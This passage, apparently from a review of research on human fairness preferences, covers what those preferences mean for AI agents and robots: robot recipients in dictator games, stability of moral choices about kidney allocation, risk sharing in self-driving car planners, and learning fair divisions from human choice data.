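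People's acceptance of an inequality depended much more on whether it came from performance or luck than on the cost of redistribution. People in different countries disagreed mainly about luck. Almås and colleagues distinguish three views. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck, libertarians accept both, and egalitarians accept neither. The meritocratic view is the most common in Western countries, but the other two have substantial support in many places. In China and India, according to AlphaGalileo, most people opposed redistributing gains that others had made by chance. If a robot raffled off a bonus and then made the winner share it, many Norwegians would probably approve, while most people in China would probably object.

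Wealth does not fully explain these differences. In an earlier experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians identical choices, and the Americans accepted significantly more inequality. In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it reflected merit, and adding a cost to redistribution had almost no effect on their choices. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that views also vary within countries. Richer people tend to be more meritocratic, so a sample of well-off professionals could misrepresent what warehouse workers want.

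People who share a fairness view may still choose different divisions because they disagree about the facts. Two meritocrats would divide Ana and Ben's bonus differently if one thought Ben moved more boxes because he worked harder and the other thought he just had the better trolley. If a data set records only the divisions they chose, researchers cannot tell whether they disagreed about fairness or about the facts.

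People also consider who deserves medical care. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) uses data from an earlier study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that might have contributed to the illness. Most participants gave the kidney to the other patient, although they could have left the decision to chance. This conflicts with allocation purely by need, and a model trained on such choices could learn to penalize people for their habits.

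### What people give to robots

Robots can also be recipients, as when the storeroom robot needs the power socket that the workers want to use. In the four studies in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026), 451 students in India and the Netherlands decided separately how much to give to each of 18 robots, including humanoids, household machines and industrial arms.

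Participants gave the robots about 48 percent of the sum when the money was imaginary and 35 percent when it was real. In the last study, participants first decided whether to give the robot anything, and only those who said yes chose an amount. The average fell to 18 percent, with refusals counted as zero.

Earlier experiments found that people give other people about 30 percent on average. The 35 percent figure for robots is similar, but Dev and colleagues did not include human recipients, so they could not compare the two directly. *Human versus robot recipients in dictator games*, a thesis based on four further studies, made that comparison. When gifts cost real money, participants sharply distinguished humans from everything else and treated robots no differently from rocks. Gifts to non-human recipients clustered at zero and at an equal split, which suggests that people first decide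 whether the sharing norm applies.

The last study by Dev and colleagues fits this explanation. Participants agreed to give something in only 38.8 percent of their decisions, so an overall average of 18 percent implies that they gave about 46 percent, or close to half, when they gave anything. An agent that learned only the average might claim about a fifth of every sum for itself, though few participants may have thought that was the right amount.

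People gave more to robots that they found likeable, humanlike or suitable for household tasks, though these traits have little to do with whether a robot needs the power socket. A manufacturer could presumably increase a robot's share by making it look friendlier, which is a reason not to treat the amount people give as evidence of what the robot should get.

### Choices people make to teach a machine

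In the studies described so far, participants had no reason to think that a machine would learn from their choices. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people choose differently when they know that one will. They had 217 people play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, accepting or rejecting offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. They told about half of them that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in each round. These participants rejected more of the 1 to 3 dollar offers than the control group did, but no more of the higher ones.

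People who expected to face the AI themselves might have rejected unfair offers because they wanted better offers later. In a second experiment with 339 people, the researchers therefore told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face the AI. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and also more offers of 4 dollars, so they seem to have applied a stricter standard of fairness.

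Participants received only a small percentage of their winnings from one round, so rejecting an unfair offer to set an example cost them at most 15 cents. The researchers also did not tell them how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it. Still, the result means that people who know they are providing training data may show how they want a machine to behave, which can differ from how they would otherwise behave themselves. Such data may be the better guide for a third-party robot. But a robot that used it to predict whether a worker will accept an offer would overestimate how often people refuse.

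People also reject more unfair offers when they instruct a representative in advance, whether that representative is a machine or a person. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2017) offered 145 people 2 or 3 of 20 lottery tickets. People who answered directly accepted 53 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who programmed a computer agent and 38 percent for those who instructed another person. The similar rates for the last two groups again suggest that planning ahead is the cause.

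These percentages are averages across two games. In the ultimatum game, participants accepted 19 percent of offers. In the impunity game, where a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share, participants accepted 65 percent. They therefore rejected about a third of the impunity game's offers, giving up their tickets without affecting the proposer. Punishing the proposer is evidently not the only reason people refuse an unfair share.

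### The same question on another day

Surveys used to train AI, such as the Moral Machine survey about accidents involving self-driving cars, usually ask each question once. This works only if people would give the same answer later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. Across two studies, 112 participants took part in up to ten sessions in two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognize.

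For pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, people almost always repeated their answer, at least 99 percent of the time in the second study. For controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time. Slips alone don't explain these departures, because participants in the second study had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time.

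In one controversial pair of patients, the first would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependant, but had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. The first patient received 63 percent of all choices. Participants gave their own more common answer 86 percent of the time. If each of them had chosen the first patient with a probability of 63 percent every time, that figure would have been only about two-thirds. Most of the split therefore came from lasting disagreement between people rather than from people changing their minds.

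*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. It analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients described by eight features. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They were less consistent when the choice was hard for them, when they weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide.

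When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. For that least stable group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over later sessions. A designer who saw only the overall error rate might blame the algorithm for errors that arise partly because people change their answers.

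An agent can know that someone's answers have changed and still not know which answer to follow. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them, or perhaps because they were tired. The later answers are better evidence in the first case, and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

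Interviews can show the reasons behind choices that seem inconsistent. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but later, when comparing two patients, used it as a sign of how good their lives would be after the transplant. The choice alone would seem to contradict the earlier statement, but the participant had found a new reason to consider ability to work. Others said they needed more information, which might change their initial judgment.

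### When people would rather toss a coin

Most surveys also require people to choose, even if they would rather not. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to toss a coin. The second group chose the coin 275 times out of 930 (30 percent).

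An analyst might handle these answers by leaving them out, or by counting each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces the forced choices:

| Treatment of coin tosses | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin available | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Leave coin tosses out | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Split each toss equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

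The differences are statistically significant, and in a close vote they could change the winner. In a hypothetical case from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people must choose between two options, and X beats Y by 10 votes to 6. If they may also decline to choose, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Y then wins whether the analyst ignores the undecided votes or splits them between X and Y.

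People may choose the coin because the patients seem about equally deserving, because both options seem bad, or both good, or because each patient has a strong claim of a different kind. The researchers turned these explanations into mathematical models. Each possible answer r gets a score S(r), and a person gives that answer with probability

P(r) = e^S(r) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(coin))

where A and B stand for choosing the first or second patient. Suppose A is better than B by 5 points for years of life gained but worse by 2 points for dependants, which leaves A ahead by 3 overall. If people toss a coin because patients seem similar, the score for choosing A is the overall difference, 3, and the score for B is −3. With a coin score of 0, the model predicts that a person chooses A 95 percent of the time and the coin 5 percent. If people toss a coin because of conflicting claims, each patient's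 score is their worst result on any single feature, so A gets −2 and B gets −5. The same coin score now predicts a coin toss 88 percent of the time.

People's reasons for choosing a coin toss also affect what a robot should do. If two workers have about equal claims to a lighter task, the robot can reasonably pick one at random. If one worker has a bad back and the other has carried the heavy boxes all week, people may choose the coin because they find the conflict difficult, in which case the robot should refer it to a manager. Other people choose the coin because they are reluctant to make such decisions at all, so their choices should not be counted as support for a lottery.

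### What a good data set would record

If the storeroom's owner collects preference data from the workers, the data set should record each person's answers separately, not just the majority's choice. Otherwise, a 51–49 split would look the same as unanimous agreement. The separate answers would also let a designer decide whether the robot should always follow the majority or sometimes divide things the way the minority prefers.

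Workers also need a way to decline to choose, with a short follow-up question about why. "Both are equally fair", "I need to know more" and "this isn't for me to decide" call for different actions by the robot. The owner should repeat some of the hard cases a few days later and ask people who change their answer why. Repeats leave less time for new cases. In Keswani and colleagues' study, 12 of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats.

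Each record should also state the participants' country and job, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they had a stake in the division. Dropout can also affect the results. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 participants but included only the 404 who completed enough valid sessions, and these people may have been unusually patient. They were also laypeople, and doctors might have chosen differently.

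A record of people's answers should include the exact question, what each person could see, whether the stakes were real, whether people decided case by case or in advance, and whether they knew their answers would train a machine. Two workers might give opposite answers about the same division because one had to say whether it was acceptable and the other whether to swap. If a designer trains a model on both answers without recording which question each worker received, the model's predictions will be unreliable for both questions.

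## How should an agent share out risk, and how much may it take for others?

The divisions so far had certain results, such as a worker carrying the heavier box or receiving a bonus. When a robot sends a worker up a shaky ladder, it assigns a chance of injury. If somebody has to climb, the robot decides who bears that risk. If it could spend part of the bonus money on a safer ladder, it also decides how much risk the workers should face. A robot can get one of these decisions right and the other wrong. For example, if it sent both workers up a rotten ladder equally often, it would share the risk evenly but still take too much risk on their behalf. The robot that Victor and colleagues built hands out risk tokens, so it decides only who bears a risk.

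When chance is involved, equality can mean equal chances or equal results. If the robot tosses a coin to choose who climbs, both workers face the same risk beforehand, but only one can end up with a broken leg. Economists call a judgment based on the chances *ex ante* and one based on the results *ex post*.

### A division as a lottery over positions

The veil of ignorance turns a question about sharing into a question about risk. *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson, 2015) gives the example of a society in which 2 percent of people live in poverty. Someone who could turn out to be any member of that society has a 2 percent chance of being poor.

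The same reasoning applies to storeroom plans B (6, 9) and D (4, 16). A worker with an equal chance of either position gets 7.5 on average under B and 10 under D, but the worst case is 6 under B and 4 under D.

The economist John Harsanyi would choose D. He thought people behind the veil should maximize expected utility, the average of how good each outcome would be for them, weighted by its probability. When everyone has an equal chance of every position and the number of people is fixed, maximizing expected utility leads to the same choice as the greatest-total rule.

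Rawls would choose B. He argued that it is rational for people behind the veil to be very cautious because they are choosing the basic rules of their society, which shape their whole lives. He also assumed that they don't know the probability of ending up in each position, so they cannot calculate an average. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* instead attributes this caution to pessimism and to a dislike of risk and of unknown odds, which it treats as cognitive biases.

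In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, a person who always avoided the worst possible outcome would never drive to work, because a fatal crash is worse than losing a job. Rawls (1974) had already insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that his reasons for the standard did not depend on the rule. If Rawls was right, the driving example counts against using maximin to choose under uncertainty, but not necessarily against giving priority to the worst-off.

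Harsanyi's rule does not always favour the larger total when the figures are amounts of money. Suppose the figures are in hundreds of dollars and x hundred dollars has a utility of −1/x, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The average utility is then −0.139 for B and −0.156 for D, so Harsanyi would also choose B. The more steeply the value of extra money falls, the closer his rule comes to maximin. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends an intermediate view, in which everyone's interests count but those of the relatively worse-off count more.

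Rawls's reasons apply better to choosing a constitution than to choosing drinks, which may be why the hotel guests studied by Gates and colleagues followed maximin less often behind the veil. Michaelson did find that people chose equal prizes more often when the stakes were higher. He asked 288 people in New York parks to imagine choosing prizes for 100 students. When the choice was between a 70-cent discount for everyone and 10-dollar gift cards for seven students, 36 percent chose the equal prize. When every amount was a hundred times larger, 61 percent did.

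Participants' choices also depended on how the options were described, even when the final amounts were the same. Participants could give 34 students 2,400 dollars each or 33 students 2,500 dollars each, and 78 percent chose the first option. That rose to 91 percent when the description included an earlier round in which 66 students dropped out, so that the second option left only one of the 34 finalists with nothing. A robot's designer could therefore get different answers from the same workers by describing a raffle in one stage or two.

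### The same people, dividing and gambling

If people treat a division as a lottery over positions, those who protect the worst-off person should also avoid risky bets for themselves. *行動科学の視点から見た行動経済学* ("Behavioral economics from the viewpoint of behavioral science"; Kameda, 2020) describes a test of this by the social psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues in 2016. In one task, participants divided money among three strangers taking part in a different study in another room. In the other, they chose gambles for themselves, each with three equally likely payoffs. Each task had 40 questions, and the experimenters paid real money for both.

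Every question offered three options. One had the highest minimum, one had the most equal amounts and one had the largest total. The researchers modelled the choices with a formula that combines the minimum and the total:

U = α · min(π₁, π₂, π₃) + (1 − α) · (π₁ + π₂ + π₃)

Here π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the amounts that the three strangers receive or the three possible results of the gamble. The weight α runs from 0, for someone who cares only about the total, to 1, for someone who cares only about the minimum. For the two workers, the formula gives plan B a score of 15 − 9α and plan D a score of 20 − 16α, so a person prefers B to D if their α is above about 0.71.

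This formula fitted both tasks better than two standard models of risk aversion, one of which penalizes the spread of the amounts. A person's α in one task correlated strongly with their α in the other. People who favoured the largest total for the strangers tended to take bigger risks for themselves, and those who favoured maximin tended to avoid risk.

The researchers also recorded what people looked at. The screen hid the amounts behind boxes marked low, medium and high, and showed each number only while the mouse pointer was over its box. Participants paid the most attention to the low amounts, especially just before they decided, and this included people who usually chose the largest total. Calculating totals doesn't explain the extra attention to the lowest amounts, because a total requires reading every number.

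Brain scans linked this concern with the minimum to activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that is active when people take another person's perspective or imagine their own future. In *From risk to fairness*, a commentary on the study, Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) add that this region appeared to pass information about the worst outcome to the caudate, which helps compute the value of each option. They caution that the scans cannot show whether the same neurons are involved in both tasks.

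The behavioural results have limits too. Both tasks used the same layout of three numbers, so some of the correlation could come from a habit of comparing the lowest numbers. Kappes and colleagues also point out that maximin never reduced the group's total benefit by much in these questions. People might abandon it if raising the smallest benefit from 4 to 4.1 meant halving everyone else's.

Kodani, Saito and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive justice and risky decisions*, added a task resembling Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which participants chose a division that would affect them without knowing which position they would get. Participants also divided money as third parties and chose gambles, and their choices in these two tasks were again linked. The strength of this link varied with their choices behind the veil, and pupil dilation, a sign of arousal, was related to these effects.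 The results fit the idea that people think about divisions and gambles in a similar way, but they are correlations, so they cannot show that a third party decides by imagining a lottery over positions. They also do not show whether the resulting division is just.

Concern for the worst-off also differs from a dislike of unequal amounts, although the two often favour the same option. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* separated them by tracking the mouse movements of people who divided money between others. Participants passed up the largest total 73 percent of the time, and differences in the minimum affected their movements more than differences in the spread. A storeroom robot that copied them would give more weight to how the worse-off worker fares than to the gap between the two workers.

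### Which path should a car take?

A self-driving car shares out risk whenever it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes this choice explicit. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on every path. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and follows the path that minimises a cost function among those at the highest level available. It then repeats the process for the next moment.

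Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how much the crash would change a person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed is calculated to change by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A planner that counted only the risk to its own passengers would therefore give little weight to avoiding the pedestrian. By design, the model excludes age, sex and other personal characteristics.

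Suppose one path exposes each of two pedestrians to a 1 percent risk, while another exposes one to 1.5 percent and the other to 0.1 percent. These risks are far higher than those in ordinary driving, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

| Measure | Even path (1%, 1%) | Uneven path (1.5%, 0.1%) | Lower is better, so choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1.0% | 0.8% | Uneven path |
| Gap between the two risks | 0 points | 1.4 points | Even path |
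| Highest individual risk | 1.0% | 1.5% | Even path |

The planner adds up several such measures, each multiplied by a weight. If it used only the average and the gap, it would choose the even path unless the weight on the gap was less than a seventh of the weight on the average.

Geisslinger and colleagues also include a maximin term, but it is based on the greatest possible harm rather than the highest risk, which can reverse the choice. Suppose each 1 percent risk on the even path is a 2 percent chance of a harm of 0.5. On the uneven path, one pedestrian has a 5 percent chance of a harm of 0.3, and the other has a 1 percent chance of a harm of 0.1. The risks are the same as in the table, but the greatest harm is lower on the uneven path, so this version of maximin selects it.

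Harm is also a much larger number than risk, because risk includes the small probability of a crash. To stop harm from dominating the sum, the planner raises the greatest harm to a power, γ. With equal weights on all three terms, the car takes the uneven path if γ is 6 and the even path if γ is 7, so the choice of γ determines which pedestrian faces the greater danger.

Another term gives less weight to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally. The reduction never reaches 100 percent, since the car would then give that person's safety no weight. Drivers of motor vehicles also bear some responsibility even when they obey the rules, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

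The software also has a maximum acceptable risk, which limits how much danger the car may create for others. With a limit of 1.2 percent, the software would reject the uneven path before comparing the two paths. With a limit of 0.5 percent, both paths would exceed it. If no other path met the limit, the software would ignore speed and comfort and minimize only the risk terms. Staying behind a cyclist usually meets the limit, so a car may not overtake dangerously to save its passenger time. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit and the weights for society to decide. They suggest using the safety of human drivers as an initial guide to the limit, though they expect people to demand significantly more safety from a machine.

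The researchers compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. One used their method with equal weights, one minimized only the car's own risk, and one ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their method left the car's own risk about the same as the own-risk planner did, but greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In total harm from simulated crashes, however, their method and the own-risk planner did about equally well for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk estimates. The test also left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

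Later work changes how the car learns and whose perspective is used to estimate risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the average, equality and maximin terms to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning, and compares it with an agent that considers only its own risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners have estimated everyone's risk from the car's perspective alone. A cyclist beside the car may not know that it is about to turn, although the car's planner has that information. The paper's planner can estimate risk from different road users' perspectives, and the estimates generally differ. It drives more cautiously when other people would find its next move hard to predict.

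It is harder to say how much extra danger people would accept for a more even division. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants could direct harm at one person or spread a larger total across a group. They chose to spread the harm in 59 percent of trials. A designer who relied on this result would have some reason to give equality weight, but not to ignore total harm.

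An agent can sometimes avoid the conflict by having people take turns. If the storeroom has two jobs with risks of 1.5 and 0.1 percent, and the workers swap jobs every shift, each faces an average risk of 0.8 percent. If they never swapped, one would face 1.5 percent on every shift. A car can rarely do this, because it may never meet the same two pedestrians again.

### Gambling on someone else's behalf

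People seem to treat choosing who bears a risk differently from choosing a gamble for one other person. According to Kappes and colleagues, participants in the 2016 experiment followed maximin more often when they divided money among three strangers than when they gambled for themselves. In *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* (Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues, 2018), 60 people chose 36 gambles for themselves and 36 for one stranger, and gave the worst outcome about the same weight in both cases. The difference may arise because a low amount in a division goes to a particular person, while a low amount in a gamble might not happen.

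When people chose for the stranger, however, they were less likely to look first at the worst outcome. In a separate brain-scanning experiment with 24 people, activity in the temporoparietal junction tracked the worst outcome when people chose for themselves and the average outcome when they chose for someone else. People who scored higher on empathic concern gave more weight to the stranger's worst outcome. How cautious an agent is when it copies such choices will therefore depend partly on whose choices it copies.

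Other experiments seem to conflict on whether people are careful with others' money. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* found that people were more willing to risk monetary harm to others than to themselves. Hamada and Hara (2020), in *Risks on Others*, found that people consistently avoided risk when others had to bear it. Both findings can be true, because a person may dislike gambling with a friend's money but dislike gambling with their own even more.

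People who judge a gamble afterwards also know how it turned out. Kuroda and Saito (2021) asked 251 Japanese students to imagine a policymaker choosing between two policies for two strangers. The safe policy gives each stranger 500,000 yen. The risky one gives each a separate 50 percent chance of 1.8 million yen and otherwise 200,000 yen, an average of 1 million, twice the safe amount. The researchers told most students how the risky policy had turned out, and asked everyone to rate both choices from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("very good").

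| Result of the risky policy | Rating of the risky choice | Rating of the safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both strangers win | 4.37 | 4.22 |
| Both lose | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| One wins and one loses | 3.77 | 4.44 |
| No result given | 4.11 | 4.20 |

People rated the risky choice significantly lower than the safe one only when the strangers ended up with different amounts. They did not rate it significantly higher even when both strangers won. The policymaker made the same decision with the same information in every case, so these ratings partly reflect luck. An agent trained on ratings that people give once they know the outcome could learn to avoid gambles that they would have approved beforehand.

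The effect came mainly from students who said in another scenario that they would prefer a safe payment, both as the decision-maker and as a recipient. After an unequal result, they rated the risky choice 3.48 on average, compared with 4.73 among students who preferred to gamble in both roles. About a quarter of all students preferred different options in the two roles, so a worker's own choice as manager is an unreliable guide to what she wants someone else to choose for her. The scenarios were hypothetical and the risky policy was unusually generous, so a more ordinary gamble might produce a different pattern. Kuroda and Saito also note that they cannot tell whether students objected to the inequality or to the loser's poor result.

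The two separate draws produce an unequal result half the time. An agent could prevent this by pooling the winnings and sharing them equally. Each person would then have a 25 percent chance of receiving 200,000 yen, a 50 percent chance of 1 million and a 25 percent chance of 1.8 million. The average stays the same, and each has a 75 percent chance of getting at least twice the safe amount.

Kameda describes a similar arrangement among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, who tend to share meat with the whole village but keep gathered food mostly within the family. Even a skilled hunter comes home with nothing almost half the time, so sharing meat works as insurance. A robot should get the workers to agree before the draw to pool their winnings, since many people object to redistributing money that someone has already won by luck. Pooling also works only for money, because workers cannot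 divide an injury between them.

Even with pooling, people will disagree about which gambles are worth taking. Ogawa and colleagues use a version of Kameda's formula with the average in place of the total. For one person facing the risky policy alone, it gives a value of 1,000,000 − 800,000α yen, which is more than the safe 500,000 only if α is below 0.625. If one worker has an α of 0.5 and another 0.7, any single policy will displease one of them. Because the draws are separate, the robot could let each worker choose. It cannot do that when one decision exposes everyone to the same danger, such as whether to keep using an old forklift, so it needs a limit that the workers or their representatives have accepted in advance.

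There is much less evidence about robots and language models. *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* (Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio, 2026) examines risk-taking when people and robots collaborate and when they compete. A designer would need to measure how much risk people take alongside a robot separately from how much they would let it take for them.

Researchers don't yet know how current language models gamble for other people. A researcher could give a model both of Kameda's tasks and estimate α from its answers, but the gambles "for itself" would be hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether a model has anything to lose. It would be more useful to have the model choose for a client who has said how much she can afford to lose, and to check whether its choices change when that amount changes. The researcher should also describe the same gamble in several ways. If the wording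 alone changes the model's choice, as it did for many of Michaelson's participants, then the person who writes the prompt is partly deciding how much risk the client takes.

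## Can an agent learn fair division by copying people's choices?

A designer with enough records of how people divide things can build an agent that imitates them, without choosing a fairness rule. Victor and colleagues built their robot this way in Montpellier, France. Others have used the method to rank kidney patients and to direct donated food.

### From an online game to a robot

The Montpellier robot began in 2022 as a master's project. Victor describes a web game that collected people's moral decisions and a later program that people could play with or against. For the full study, Victor and colleagues trained their model on the decisions of 188 players using XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees. The model uses the recipients' age and sex and whether each is a human or a robot, and can divide things between two humans or between a human and a robot.

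The researchers report that the model predicted people's decisions accurately. They also ran a Turing test, which checks whether people can tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. Participants saw the model's decisions as morally acceptable and similar to people's. The researchers also observed how people reacted to the robot's decisions. The robot detected the physical characteristics of the two people in front of it before handing out reward, effort and risk tokens.

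The project shows that a robot can look at two people and divide things between them without anyone writing a rule for how to do it. But age, sex and humanness are a small part of what people consider when dividing things. A robot that knew only these traits could not account for Ana's old trolley, Ben's medicine or the bonus a manager wrongly denied Ana. At best, it would reproduce what people choose when they know almost nothing about the recipients. Whether age and sex should count at all is a separate question.

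The robot can also misperceive people. If it mistakes a worker of 45 for one of 60, it will make the division that people would choose for a different pair. The tokens also limit what the trial can show about acceptance, because someone who accepts a risk token might still refuse to climb a shaky ladder.

### How boosted trees learn a choice

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' error.

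Suppose a designer has 100 decisions about whether Ana or another recipient carries a heavy box. People gave the box to Ana in 4 of the 40 cases where the other recipient was a robot, and in 36 of the 60 cases where the other recipient was a human. The program first predicts a 50 percent chance that Ana carries the box in every case. Its error in each case is the result (1 if Ana carried the box, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability, so every error is 0.5 or −0.5.

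The program then looks for the question that best separates the positive errors from the negative ones. "Is the other recipient a robot?" does this well, because the errors add up to −16 in the robot cases and 6 in the human ones. The program calculates a correction w for each group:

w = Σ(y − p) / (Σp(1 − p) + λ)

Here y is the result in each case, p is the predicted probability and λ is a penalty that shrinks the correction, especially for small groups. If λ is 1, the correction is −16/11 = −1.45 for the robot cases and 6/16 = 0.38 for the human ones.

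The program adds only a fraction of each correction, such as 0.3, to a running score that starts at 0, so that no single tree changes the predictions too much. It converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). After the first tree, the predicted chance that Ana carries the box falls from 50 to 39 percent when the other recipient is a robot, and rises to 53 percent when the other is human. The program then recalculates the errors and builds the next tree. If that tree uses the same question, the prediction for a robot falls again, to 32 percent. After many trees, the predictions approach the rates in the data, which are 10 percent for a robot and 60 percent for a human.

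A decision tree can also split each group again by a second factor. It might show that Ana's age affects people's decisions when the other recipient is human but not when it is a robot. A formula that added a fixed number of points for age would miss this difference unless the designer included it.

With enough trees, a model this flexible could memorize the quirks of the 188 people in the data. The designer should therefore test it on decisions that were not used in training, preferably from people who were not in the training data at all, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

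Disagreement also limits how accurate such a model can be. If 70 percent of people choose division A for a certain pair and 30 percent choose B, a model that knows only the pair can predict at most 70 percent of those choices, which it does by predicting A every time. A robot that acts on this prediction will always choose A, so workers who would have received the better share under B never get it. The robot could instead choose A at random 70 percent of the time, but it would then treat identical pairs differently, and copying people's choices does not determine which approach is fairer.

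### Scores from paired comparisons

Boosted trees can use many kinds of data. When the data consist of choices between two options, a simpler method is to give each option a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, s:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

McElfresh and colleagues used this formula for choices between kidney patients, with an added option to toss a coin. If 70 of 100 people choose A over B, the odds are 7 to 3, so A's score is higher than B's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If 70 of 100 also choose B over C, A's score is 1.69 higher than C's. The model then predicts that 84 of 100 people would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared them.

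The prediction can be wrong. If only 60 people choose A over C, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the model can only approximate them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a smaller mismatch. Of 100 people, 63 choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The fitted model predicts 64, 71 and 59. Small errors remain because the model has only two independent score differences with which to fit three results.

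### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues applied the model to kidney exchanges. A patient may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but medically incompatible. An exchange finds groups of such pairs in which each donor's kidney suits another pair's patient. People can't search all possible combinations, so many exchanges use an algorithm. Often several combinations allow the same number of transplants, and the algorithm must pick one.

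The researchers first asked 100 people to name characteristics that a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not consider. Eighty answers favoured considering age and 10 opposed it, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 answers in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. Most people did not consider race an acceptable factor, and the researchers left it out.

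They then described eight imaginary patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs of patients, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers report the scores in the form e^s, so that the chance of choosing A over B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. They set the highest score to 1:

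| Patient | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

These scores measure how widely people agree, not how much better they think one choice is. The first patient's score is more than four times that of the 30-year-old with cancer because the model predicts that 81 percent of people would save the first patient over the second. This does not mean that saving the first patient is worth letting four patients like the second die, because nobody in the survey compared one patient with several.

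For this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then selects the combination with the highest total score among those that reach this number. To check whether the size of the scores mattered, they replaced them with almost equal values, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results barely changed.

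Using the scores to break ties had a large effect on some patients. The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The algorithm matched about 62 percent of pairs overall with or without the scores. Without them, this rate was about the same for all eight types of patient, but when the scores were used, the algorithm matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O and can receive a kidney only from a type O donor.

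The scores also turn the preferences of narrow majorities into fixed priorities. Going by the table, about 60 percent of people would choose the 30-year-old who drank heavily over the 70-year-old who rarely drank, when both are otherwise healthy. In a tie between these two patients, the algorithm would choose the younger one every time.

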